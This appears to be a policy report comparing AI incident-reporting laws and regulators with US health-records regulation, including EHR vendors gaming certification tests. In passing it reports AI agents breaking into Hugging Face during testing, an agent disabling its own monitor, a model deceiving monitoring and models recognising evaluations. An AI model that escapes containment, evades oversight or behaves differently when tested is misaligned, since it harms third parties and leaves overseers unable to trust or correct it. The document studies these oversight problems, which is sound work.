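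The Hugging Face break-in shows how California can seek information through an investigation instead. Although the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. At the start of October his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to hand over more detail on the security of its models and the risks they pose, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported the state's claim that poor security practices had made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

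The state can compel answers, but through a different agency, and in this case more than two months after the event. The process also worked because the break-in was already public. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, had predicted that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The Hugging Face case fits that prediction. Cal OES could forward a troubling report to the attorney general, which could lead to a subpoena even if the incident were not public, but someone at Cal OES would first have to recognise from a short statement that the incident was troubling.

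A company that receives a subpoena calls its lawyers, and engineers who might have explained a confusing log by phone stop talking. Cal OES would probably get more information sooner if it had a modest power to ask for clarification by a deadline, without accusing the company of anything.

The state's advisers want to go well beyond that. In November the governor's office released recommendations that would widen incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Cal OES was consulted on the report, but none of the recommendations are law. A shutdown power would give officials the kind of decision they now lack, but they would need much better information to make it. Nobody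 could responsibly order a company to switch off a widely used model based on a four-item form that arrived two weeks after the developer noticed a problem. The state would need people who could question the developer's engineers within hours and understand the answers.

### New York and the federal centre

New York has assigned this work to its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and so is used to questioning companies closely. Its new AI office has barely begun to hire, but the office's funding looks more secure than California's because it comes partly from the developers.

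The office can demand more information by regulation, which is a stronger power than any in SB 53's reporting section, but officials writing a rule have to anticipate what they will want to know. If a developer reports that a model deceived its monitoring system, the useful questions (which monitor, for how long, and who noticed) depend on the details of that case. A rule requiring developers to answer the office's reasonable questions by a set date might cover more than a long list of extra fields.

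The federal government has the opposite mix of strengths. Its main technical body for this work is part of NIST, the standards institute, and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. NSA (2026) gives the body's current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre has tested companies' models under voluntary agreements, so its staff should be better placed than most state officials to understand an incident report. But NIST is not a regulator, so a developer can refuse if the centre asks for its logs.

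The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October is meant to make good answers possible. As Hoefer describes it, developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and write a report. An official with access to those records would need to ask far fewer follow-up questions. Health auditors work from patients' charts for the same reason.

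The three agencies will have to agree on what they are collecting. The guidance covers control incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but NSA's press release describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" that the user did not intend. A developer following the press release could reasonably not report an agent that disabled its own monitor during a test and did nothing else. The difference may just be loose drafting, but Connecticut's auditors blamed misunderstood rules for most of the infections that hospitals missed. It is also unclear how these voluntary channels will fit with the separate reporting process that the White House task force is designing.

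### The EU can demand answers

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers on paper of all these recipients. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the office, can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model through an ordinary user connection or by examining the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the office to risks, which gives it a source of information besides the companies.

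It is also better staffed. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, though many of them promote AI, fund research or work on parts of the Act unrelated to frontier models.

By mid-October, the 2026 incidents had prompted the Commission to ask both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), which relayed a report by Euronews. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

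Those are the right questions to ask, because a description of how a company isolates its test environments helps show whether a break-in could happen again, while an account of one break-in tells an official only what went wrong that time. But the AI Act may not cover these events at all. It exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests in which these agents escaped. If they are right, developers might not have to answer follow-up questions about models still in testing, even from the office with the most power to ask them.

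## How have companies resisted or escaped reporting mandates?

Companies in US health care have often escaped duties to share data, either lawfully or at least without a penalty. EHR vendors relied on fees, contracts and slow enforcement of the ban on information blocking. The insurer Liberty Mutual, acting as an employer, won a Supreme Court case that freed many large employers from state reporting laws. Similarly, if the AI Act's research exemption covers models still in testing, developers will have avoided the Commission's questions without breaking any law.

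### Why would a vendor want data to be hard to move?

A clinic that changes its EHR has to move years of patient records to the new system. Suppose a rival's product would save the clinic $50,000 over the life of a contract, but the current vendor charges $80,000 to export the records in a form the rival's system can read. The clinic will stay with its current vendor, even though the rival offers better value.

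Poor data exchange can also bring a vendor new customers. If a large hospital can easily share records only with clinics that use the same software, nearby clinics have a reason to buy it. A vendor that sells its own scheduling or billing tools may prefer to withhold data that competing apps need.

Alston & Bird's *Information Blocking Enforcement Enters a New Phase* (2026) lists the practices that led Congress to act: excessive fees, restrictive contracts, strategic delays and proprietary APIs. An API is the connection through which one program requests data from another, and a nonstandard one forces every outside company to build its own link. Delay takes even less effort, since a vendor can take months to register an app. In December 2024, ONC said on its blog that health care providers and app developers were still complaining about how certified vendors ran their APIs, and that some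 of the conduct might break certification rules.

ONC had described most of these practices to Congress in its *Report on Health Information Blocking* (2015). It had received about 60 unsolicited complaints the year before, many about vendors' fees for sending or exporting records. ONC defined blocking narrowly, as interference that was both knowing and unreasonable, because connections can fail for innocent reasons and are expensive to build. It could not tell Congress how common blocking was, partly because some vendors' contracts barred customers from discussing prices and terms, which kept the customers who knew most from sharing evidence.

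Adler-Milstein and Pfeifer tried to fill this gap with a national survey in *Information Blocking* (2017). Half of their respondents said that EHR vendors routinely blocked information, and a quarter said the same of hospitals. The most common complaints about vendors were that their products exchanged data poorly and that their fees were unrelated to cost.

The respondents were HIE leaders, who were well placed to see exchanges fail but weren't neutral, because some vendors run exchange networks that compete with HIEs. An HIE leader also can't easily tell a deliberate obstacle from a bad product. The survey supports the view that blocking was widespread, but it doesn't show that half of all vendors did it.

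### Contracts that kept safety problems quiet

Some contracts also restricted what customers could say about faults in the software. These "gag clauses" could stop a hospital from showing others a screen that had led a doctor to order the wrong dose. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, warned in *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2011) that such terms made it harder to learn about dangerous products.

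In 2015 the news outlet Politico used public records requests to obtain 11 contracts between health systems and six large vendors. All but one contained a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public. Vendors said the clauses protected their intellectual property. That is plausible for software designs, but a clause broad enough to protect every screen also covers screens that show faults.

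The Cures Act barred vendors, as a condition of certification, from restricting communication about their products' safety, usability or security. ONC's 2020 rule gave the strongest protection to hazard reports made to government agencies, but let vendors limit some other disclosures, for example by capping the number of screenshots a customer could share.

AI developers could impose similar terms on their business customers. A company that builds a product on a developer's model may be the first to see the model fail. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees, so they would probably not help a customer whose contract forbids it from describing the failure.

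### Epic's campaign against the 2020 rule

ONC's proposed rule would have required vendors to let patients send their records to an app of their choice. In January 2020, CNBC reported that Judy Faulkner, chief executive of Epic, one of the largest EHR vendors, had emailed hospital leaders urging them to oppose the rule. About 60 health systems signed a letter of objection. Epic also said it might sue.

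Epic's main argument was about privacy. Federal health privacy law binds hospitals but generally not an app that a patient downloads, so the app's maker could sell the data it received. The records might also include details about relatives who had not consented to sharing them. Epic cited research finding that 79% of health apps shared or resold data. The figure came from a 2019 study in the medical journal BMJ, which tested 24 Android apps about medicines and found that 19 shared user data. That sample was too small and specialised to represent health apps in general.

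Vendors also objected over security and cost. Every new connection gives attackers another way in, and vendors want to recover the expense of building and maintaining it. Epic feared that competitors could use the rule to copy its software.

Alex Azar, the health secretary, dismissed such warnings as "scare tactics". But the privacy risk was real, even though Epic also had a commercial interest in raising it. The final rule kept patients' right to use apps and let hospitals and vendors give them factual warnings about an app's privacy practices. It also limited the ban at first to a core set of data. ONC extended the ban to nearly all electronic records in October 2022. It is unclear how much of this was due to Epic, since many hospitals and other vendors had also asked for changes.

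### Nine years from ban to first notices

Congress banned information blocking in December 2016 but left the details to regulators. ONC's rules began to apply in April 2021. The inspector general completed the penalty rule for vendors and networks in mid-2023, and the penalties took effect that September. According to Alston & Bird, the penalties do not apply retroactively, so a vendor that blocked data between April 2021 and August 2023 broke a federal rule but could not be fined for it. Payment cuts for providers followed in mid-2024.

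On 11 February 2026, ONC announced that it had begun sending vendors notices about possible breaches of their certification. Pitman and Franco (2026) say in *The Wait Is Over* that there had been no enforcement since 2021. During that time, complaints had been arriving through a public website.

| Count published | Submissions | Possible claims of blocking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 299 | 274 | Mintz |
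| August 2025 | 1,420 | 1,336 | ASTP |
| March 2026 | 1,888 | 1,792 | ONC |

The early count comes from Mintz's *ONC Publishes Report, Commentary on Information Blocking Rule Claims Trends* (2022), and the August 2025 count from ASTP (2025), a name ONC also used at the time. Submissions averaged about 27 a month up to August 2025 and about 67 a month over the next seven months. In early September 2025, HHS-OIG and ONC issued an enforcement alert in which they promised more resources and asked the public for reports. People may have been more willing to complain once they thought someone would act, though the publicity alone could explain much of the rise.

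ONC's *Information Blocking Claims* (2026) stresses that a claim is only an allegation. Of the 1,792 claims, 1,407 named a health care provider and 293 named a certified vendor. There are vastly more providers than vendors, so these counts don't show that providers are the worse offenders. Patients also made 1,096 of the claims, and they can see that a hospital hasn't sent a record but can't see the vendor contract that may be the cause.

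Only seven information-blocking claims in five years came from a health information exchange (HIE) or similar network. Yet 71% of HIEs said in 2025 that they had experienced possible blocking (Olsen, 2026, *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*). They may have decided that complaining was pointless while nobody enforced the ban. They may also have been reluctant to report vendors whose cooperation they need to move data. A business that has built its product on one developer's AI model could be just as reluctant to report that developer.

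#### What can a notice lead to?

Thomas Keane, the head of ONC, told a conference in 2026 that a vendor can respond to a nonconformity notice and, if it is breaking the rules, will have to follow a plan to fix the problem. The notice itself is not a fine, and Healthcare Dive reported that ONC would withdraw certification only if the vendor did not follow the plan.

Withdrawing a vendor's certification could also hurt its customers. Hospitals need a certified EHR to avoid Medicare's payment cut, so a hospital could lose money because of its vendor's conduct unless Medicare exempted it. North Carolina faced a similar difficulty when its only sanction threatened patients' access to care. The risk of losing customers may persuade a vendor to settle quickly, but regulators will hesitate to withdraw certification from a vendor that serves hundreds of hospitals.

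Fines fall more directly on the vendor. The $1 million maximum applies to each violation, and Keane was pleased that the law "doesn't say exactly what an instance constitutes" because the total could be very large. A vendor could also dispute the vague wording in court. The inspector general's page on information blocking, updated in late May 2026, describes each step from complaint to appeal but mentions no penalties. McDermott's *Information Blocking Archives* reports that investigations were under way early in the year and that officials would not say when they might act. No fine seems to have become public by early December.

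Reported information blocking has fallen even without fines. In 2019, more than 90% of exchange organisations reported it. ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders’ Perceptions of Information Blocking* reports that 19% of hospitals perceived an instance in 2025, less than half the 2021 share. The ban may have worked by changing which practices companies thought they could defend, or because they expected penalties eventually. Better technical standards and new national networks could also have reduced blocking without changing companies' motives. The surveys record perceptions, so they can't separate these explanations.

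#### Did the government loosen the rules in 2026?

ONC loosened its certification rules, though by less than it had planned. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of its 60 criteria and revising seven more. The final rule in October 2026 removed 14 and revised seven, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports a projected saving of $1.5 billion in compliance costs.

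The same proposal would have made the information blocking rules stricter, but ONC postponed that part. One change concerned the "manner exception", which can protect a vendor that supplies data in the way the requester asked, on agreed terms. ONC's fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, says some companies may be wrongly citing the exception to persuade requesters to accept terms it has never covered. ONC wanted to state explicitly that the exception does not protect contracts above the market rate, take-it-or-leave-it contracts or unconscionable terms. The ban on information blocking remains in force, but vendors can still dispute how far the exception extends.

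### How an employer defeated Vermont's claims database

*Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016) concerned a Vermont law that required insurers and others that pay for health care to send the state their claims, which show what treatment each patient received and what it cost. The state put the claims in an "all-payer claims database" to study prices and the use of care.

Liberty Mutual ran a self-insured health plan for its employees, meaning it paid their medical bills itself instead of buying insurance. The plan covered more than 80,000 people, including 137 in Vermont. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts processed the claims, so it held the data. In 2011 Vermont ordered Blue Cross to hand over the data. If it refused, it could face fines of $2,000 a day and a suspension of its right to operate in the state. Liberty Mutual told Blue Cross not to comply and sued.

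Its case rested on ERISA, a 1974 federal law on employee benefit plans. ERISA displaces state laws that "relate to" such plans. Read literally, that phrase could cover almost any law, so the courts had narrowed it. Under their reading, ERISA displaces a state law if, among other things, the law governs a central matter of plan administration or interferes with administering plans uniformly nationwide.

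The Supreme Court ruled for Liberty Mutual by six votes to two. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion reasoned in these steps:

1. ERISA already requires plans to keep records and report to the federal government, so reporting is a central part of running a plan.
2. Vermont's law also required detailed reports, and other states could require different ones.
3. Plans would then face many sets of rules, which is what ERISA was meant to prevent.
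4. The plan did not have to wait until it had suffered large costs before it could object.

Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, disputed that the two kinds of report overlapped. ERISA's reports help the federal government check that plans are sound and properly run, whereas Vermont wanted to know about health care. Blue Cross already had the claims because it had paid them, and Liberty Mutual had not shown that sending them would be a serious burden. The dissent seems stronger on the facts of this plan, but the majority was worried about dozens of states each writing their own forms.

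States could still collect data from ordinary insurers and public programmes, but they could no longer compel self-insured employers covered by ERISA to report. The Kaiser Family Foundation's 2016 employer survey found that 61% of workers with employer health cover were in plans that were at least partly self-insured, so states lost the power to demand data on roughly that share of these workers. The actual loss was smaller, since some employers kept sending data voluntarily, and it varied by state. Large employers are more likely to self-insure, so the missing people were not a random sample, and a state could easily mistake a change in who reported for a change in the cost of care.

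Justice Breyer agreed with the majority, which removed the states' mandate for the sake of national uniformity, but he suggested that the federal Labor Department could collect the data and share them with states. In a law passed in December 2020, Congress instead told the department to develop a standard format that self-insured plans could use voluntarily, and no national mandate replaced the states' mandate.

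### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed a much stronger AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, maintain the ability to shut a model down, and not release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting many of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

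Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and could give the public false confidence while smaller models caused harm. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

SB 1047 would also have required reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with SB 53's usual 15 days. Under SB 1047, an event counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. A model could increase that risk by acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, for example. The break-in at Hugging Face might well have qualified, though OpenAI could have disputed whether it raised the risk of critical harm.

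*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to technology industry lobbying. OpenAI and other companies did lobby against the bill. But SB 53's author also needed a bill that the governor would sign after vetoing an earlier one, so the narrower text doesn't by itself show how much lobbying achieved.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

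On 21 August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development.

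The request was narrow because OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass "a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, but an agent disabling its own developer's monitoring would not, because no third party was involved. Anthropic's visa applications would probably not qualify either, because the model submitted forms to a government website but took no confidential information from it.

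OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident*, reports the concern that costly safeguards would hinder competitors and protect OpenAI's lead. Darren Kimura, a chief executive he interviewed, said that large companies may be able to absorb costs that their rivals cannot. OpenAI had already introduced at least some of the controls it wanted the state to require of others, and said they had taken "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research.

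This charge is plausible but weaker for frontier AI than it would be for most industries. SB 53's computing threshold excludes ordinary start-ups, but it covers some companies much smaller than OpenAI, and a monitoring duty with a large fixed cost would burden them more. Legislators could test the charge by asking what a smaller developer would need to spend, and by adjusting the monitoring method while keeping the same duty to detect and report break-ins.

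A self-interested company can still propose a good rule. Epic had commercial reasons to oppose the 2020 rule, but it was right that apps could misuse patients' data. With OpenAI, it is probably more useful to look for incidents that its proposed definition would leave out than to judge its motives.

### Should federal law replace the state laws?

AI companies have also sought federal preemption, partly to avoid a complicated set of state rules. Congress rejected the broadest version in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have placed a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models.

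The draft met opposition from several directions. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced in July, replaced the general ban on regulating development with a list of subjects. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning:

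- transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models;
- outside audits and independent verification;
- incident reporting.

States could keep laws of general application, rules for how people deploy and use AI, protections for minors, and their own purchasing rules, so a state could still refuse to buy from a developer that did not report. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets, so the preemption would cover laws already in force despite the word "new". The summary gives no end date for the preemption, while the June draft limited it to three years.

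#### The case for one national standard

Obernolte says developers need "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A single national rule would also produce better data, because nobody could add up the reports if every state defined an incident differently. Disease surveillance already has this problem.

A federal office could also compare reports with classified intelligence, and it could hire one team of specialists instead of leaving each state to compete for the same few people. Most of the companies' models are available in every state, so a loss of control would not be mainly a local problem. And the FRONTIER Act defines an incident more broadly than the states do, so preemption would not simply weaken reporting.

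The complaint about a patchwork of state rules is less convincing for incident reports today, because the three states' definitions are nearly identical and a developer that has written one report can send it to all three with little extra work. The concern is stronger for the future, since the advice that Newsom's office released in November could lead California to go well beyond the other two states.

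#### The case for state laws

States have already passed reporting laws, and California has been receiving reports while Congress debates a federal law. A state can also change its law quickly after an incident reveals a gap, and other states can see how the change works before copying it. In the statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, said that the bill was "not perfect" and "only the first step". If Congress then failed to go further on incident reporting, the bill would prevent states from doing so.

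The health care record is another reason for caution. After *Gobeille*, states lost data that the federal government wasn't collecting at the time, and the health department still hasn't built the emergency network that Congress first ordered in 2006. The FRONTIER Act would create a new office in the Commerce Department and give it 180 days to write three sets of rules. If the state duties ended before that office could receive and understand reports, developers would for a time not be required to give useful reports to anyone.

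States would keep more access to information under this bill than Vermont kept after *Gobeille*, because they could opt in to receive the federal reports. But if Congress or a later agency narrowed what developers must report, every state would lose the omitted information at once.

Congress could keep most of the benefits of a national standard without this risk. It could write a common form and definition and let states require more, as federal health privacy law allows stricter state privacy rules. Developers would still face some differences between states. Alternatively, Congress could override state reporting duties only after an outside body confirmed that the federal office was receiving reports, asking follow-up questions and sharing the answers with the states. That would give developers, who want a single set of rules, a reason to help the federal office succeed.

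## Can a regulator rely on tests that developers run on their own products?

Much of what AI developers tell regulators, under state or federal law, comes from tests they ran on their own models. EHR vendors faced a stricter system, in which an independent laboratory tested their software, but federal prosecutors still accused several of them of cheating.

### How EHR vendors passed certification

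HITECH paid doctors and hospitals only for using certified software, so a vendor whose product failed certification would have struggled to sell it. To be certified, a product had to pass tests at an accredited laboratory and then win approval from an accredited certification body. The tester followed a script, which might involve prescribing a particular drug and checking that the software produced the right standard code for it. The scripts were public and the same for every product, so vendors could prepare.

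A standard code lets a pharmacy's computer recognise a drug whatever name the doctor's software uses. A properly built EHR looks up the code in a complete database. According to the government's complaint, eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, typed only the 16 codes that the test called for into its software. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* lists other alleged faults: the software kept an inaccurate log of what users did, did not always check reliably for drug interactions, and did not meet the rules for moving patient records to another vendor's system.

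eClinicalWorks and some of its employees settled in 2017 for $155 million. The company denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations. Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations* (2017) quotes a statement in which the company said it had tested its software before release and had dealt with certification problems through the government's process. The company said it settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a long case.

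A private lawsuit, not the certification system, brought the case to light. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, sued under the False Claims Act. This law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money and keep a share of what the government recovers. Delaney's share was about $30 million.

HIStalk, a health IT news site, noted that the certification test was public and never changed, so a certifier who watched only for the expected outputs could not easily detect fraud. A test using randomly chosen drugs would have been much harder to cheat on. Suppose doctors commonly prescribe 2,000 drugs. Software with codes for only 16 of them has a 0.8% chance of handling one drug picked at random. Even a vendor that typed in codes for 300 drugs would pass a random test of five drugs less than once in 10,000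 tries.

The doctors who used the software had told the government it was compliant, and they believed it was. McDermott's *False Claims Act Settlement with eClinicalWorks Raises Questions* suggests that this is partly why prosecutors did not pursue them for the HITECH payments they had received. HIStalk estimated that the company's customers could have received around $2 billion in these payments, though much of that may have gone to doctors who would also have qualified with a compliant product.

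In 2019 Greenway Health paid $57.25 million to settle similar claims. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million*, the company altered its test-run software so that the certifier would think the product could use the required clinical vocabulary. An earlier version of the software also miscalculated how often doctors gave patients a summary after a visit, a figure that helped decide who got paid. Greenway allegedly knew about the error and did not fix it, so that its customers would keep qualifying for payment. Its chief executive said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Greenway Health Hit with $57M Fine to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*.

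In 2023, NextGen Healthcare settled for $31 million over government allegations that it had passed certification tests using a separate product built only to run the test scripts. The government alleged that the electronic health record (EHR) software NextGen actually sold couldn't properly perform functions such as recording vital signs. The whistleblowers were two health professionals at a facility that used the software, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million*. By then the US attorney's office in Vermont had resolved five investigations of EHR companies.

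A former official on the certification programme, writing on The Health Care Blog after the eClinicalWorks case, advised chief executives to ask their staff whether the software they tested was exactly the software they sold. He thought that in many cases it wasn't. He gave no figures, and five investigations can't show how common cheating was among hundreds of vendors. He also described vendors passing the test for exchanging data and then charging customers extra to switch the feature on, which was legal and probably more widespread.

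### Checking products after the sale

The Cures Act of 2016 made certification depend on two kinds of evidence from actual use. The first is real-world testing. Each year a vendor had to plan tests of its certified products in the kinds of clinic or hospital that buy them, carry out the tests and publish the results. Vendors first did this in 2022.

The vendor still chooses the tests, and some are easy to pass. TenEleven (2021) planned to log in to an account named "realworldtest", open a named patient's record, tick some boxes and check that the changes had saved. For data export, it planned to count the exports over two weeks. That count could show that clinics use the feature, but it would not detect an error such as every exported file missing the patient's allergies. This is one vendor's plan, and others may have done better.

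The second is the Insights condition, under which vendors report statistics on how customers use their products. It carries out a reporting programme that the Cures Act ordered, as McDermott+'s *ONC Final Rule Adopts New Health IT Certification Requirements* explains. ONC's rule of early 2024 set seven measures. One covers apps that request data in FHIR, a standard format for health records. In simplified form, it is:

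(active installations from which an app received at least one piece of data) ÷ (all active installations of the vendor's product)

Suppose apps received data from 150 of a vendor's 1,000 active installations, or 15%. If the figure for a rival with similar customers is 80%, an official has good reason to ask whether the first vendor is charging too much for the connection or leaving it switched off. A certification test can't reveal this, because the tester checks only whether the feature works.

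The measure has limits. A clinic whose patients don't use apps lowers the figure, and an installation that returned one blood result counts as much as one that returned a million. The vendor also calculates the figure itself. Greenway's alleged error was in this kind of statistic, so Insights data would need outside checks, like the validation audits of hospitals' infection reports.

#### What happened to the two schemes?

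Vendors have long complained about certification. The former official recalled their message as "Trust us and don't make us do this busywork" and accepted that some of the criticism was fair.

Under the 2024 rule, vendors were to collect the first Insights data in 2026 and report them in July 2027, more than ten years after Congress asked for them. In April 2025 ONC said it would enforce only the measure on apps and FHIR. It wanted to spare vendors costs that they could not recover if it later dropped the requirements, according to its *Insights Condition and Maintenance of Certification Enforcement Discretion*. ONC also stopped expecting vendors to submit plans for real-world tests, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*.

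In December 2025 ONC proposed to make both changes permanent. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, vendors would have to publish full real-world results only for a few features that let outside software request data. Prescribing is not one of these features, so a vendor that faked it by typing in 16 drug codes would not have to publish results for it.

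The final rule came out on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The rule kept 39 certification criteria unchanged, including the basic privacy and security requirements. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. Even if ONC later brought back the other six Insights measures, complete 2026 data for them would probably not exist, because vendors had no reason to collect it.

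In the same rule, ONC dropped the requirement that vendors show clinicians a "model card" for predictive AI tools in certified EHRs, along with requirements to manage the tools' risks (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The model card, required since the 2024 rule, covered matters such as the training data and how well the tool worked for different groups of patients. A doctor who wants to know how a sepsis warning tool performed in testing now has to rely on whatever the vendor chooses to publish.

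### What does an AI evaluation score mean?

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 40% on a test of troubleshooting experiments with viruses. A regulator would need several other facts to judge from that score whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

| Detail | How it changes the meaning of the score |
|---|---|
| Model version | Developers often keep training a model after the first tests, so the score may belong to a version that nobody will use |
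| Tools and effort | A model may score much higher if it can search the web, run code or reason for longer |
| Number of attempts | A model that succeeds on 10% of tries will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time |
| Safeguards | If the model was set to refuse dangerous requests, a low score may reflect refusals instead of ignorance |
| Human baseline | 40% is alarming if specialists score 25%, and less so if they score 90% |
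| Uncertainty | With 50 questions, the usual 95% range around 40% runs from about 26% to 54% |

A developer can make a model look safer than it is without lying. If it tests an early version, gives the model no tools, allows one attempt and leaves the safeguards on, the model will probably get a low score for dangerous abilities. This makes AI safety tests harder to police than EHR certification, because an EHR vendor that made little effort would fail its test, whereas an AI developer that makes little effort to draw out a dangerous ability gets a reassuring result.

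*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report the results of internal and external evaluations, together with the underlying code and data. Independent specialists, for example in biosecurity, would see much of the safety information along with officials, since a government may lack expertise in a particular risk. Three of the ten contributors worked on the paper while at Google DeepMind, so at least some people inside a leading developer thought such detailed reporting was reasonable. SB 53 requires much less, only a summary of the assessment and its results.

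### How much do developers disclose?

In 2025 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. A good report under STREAM explains which threat the test represents, how the testers built and graded it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, what the model scored, how people or other models did, and what the developer concluded.

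*What Do Model Reports Say About Their ChemBio Benchmark Evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed model reports available with this standard: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each included useful details that the others left out, so any of the companies could have improved its report by adding the kinds of detail its rivals provided. All three did poorly at providing example test questions and a detailed list of the test conditions.

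That second gap matters more for a regulator, because whether a low score is reassuring depends largely on the conditions. The comparison is small, and the companies wrote the reports before SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. Repeating the comparison on reports written under the law, and including developers that publish less, would be useful.

A broader study suggests that developers can also become less open. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the criteria and the list of companies, so the drop overstates any real decline. Many of the points are for disclosures on topics like training data and energy use, which have little to do with safety tests.

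Developers have good reasons not to publish every test question. Examples from a biological weapons test may be dangerous, and questions that appear online can end up in the next model's training data and inflate its score. But neither problem prevents a developer from sending the questions to a regulator in confidence.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. This would help officials compare models only if the reports contained the same kinds of facts. The bill also lets the Commerce Department prescribe formats for reports, according to the U.S. House of Representatives text. The department could probably use this power to require fields like those in the table above without Congress writing them into law. A developer could still exaggerate its efforts, but it would have to make a specific false statement rather than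 leave a field blank.

### When the product recognises the test

Stanley Nachimson, a health IT consultant, compared eClinicalWorks with Volkswagen in RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. The cars emitted far more on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring the cars' emissions while driving them.

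AI models can have either of the problems seen in these two cases. The eClinicalWorks software contained the test answers, so it did not need to detect the test, while Volkswagen's software detected the test and changed its behaviour.

The closest AI equivalent of typing in the drug codes is a model trained on the test questions. Developers can also submit a version that customers don't get. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. It came second, while the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its own rules. Meta denied training on test questions, and the ranking measured popularity, not safety. An official reading a system card should still ask the question that the former EHR official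 wanted vendors to ask.

#### How well do models recognise tests?

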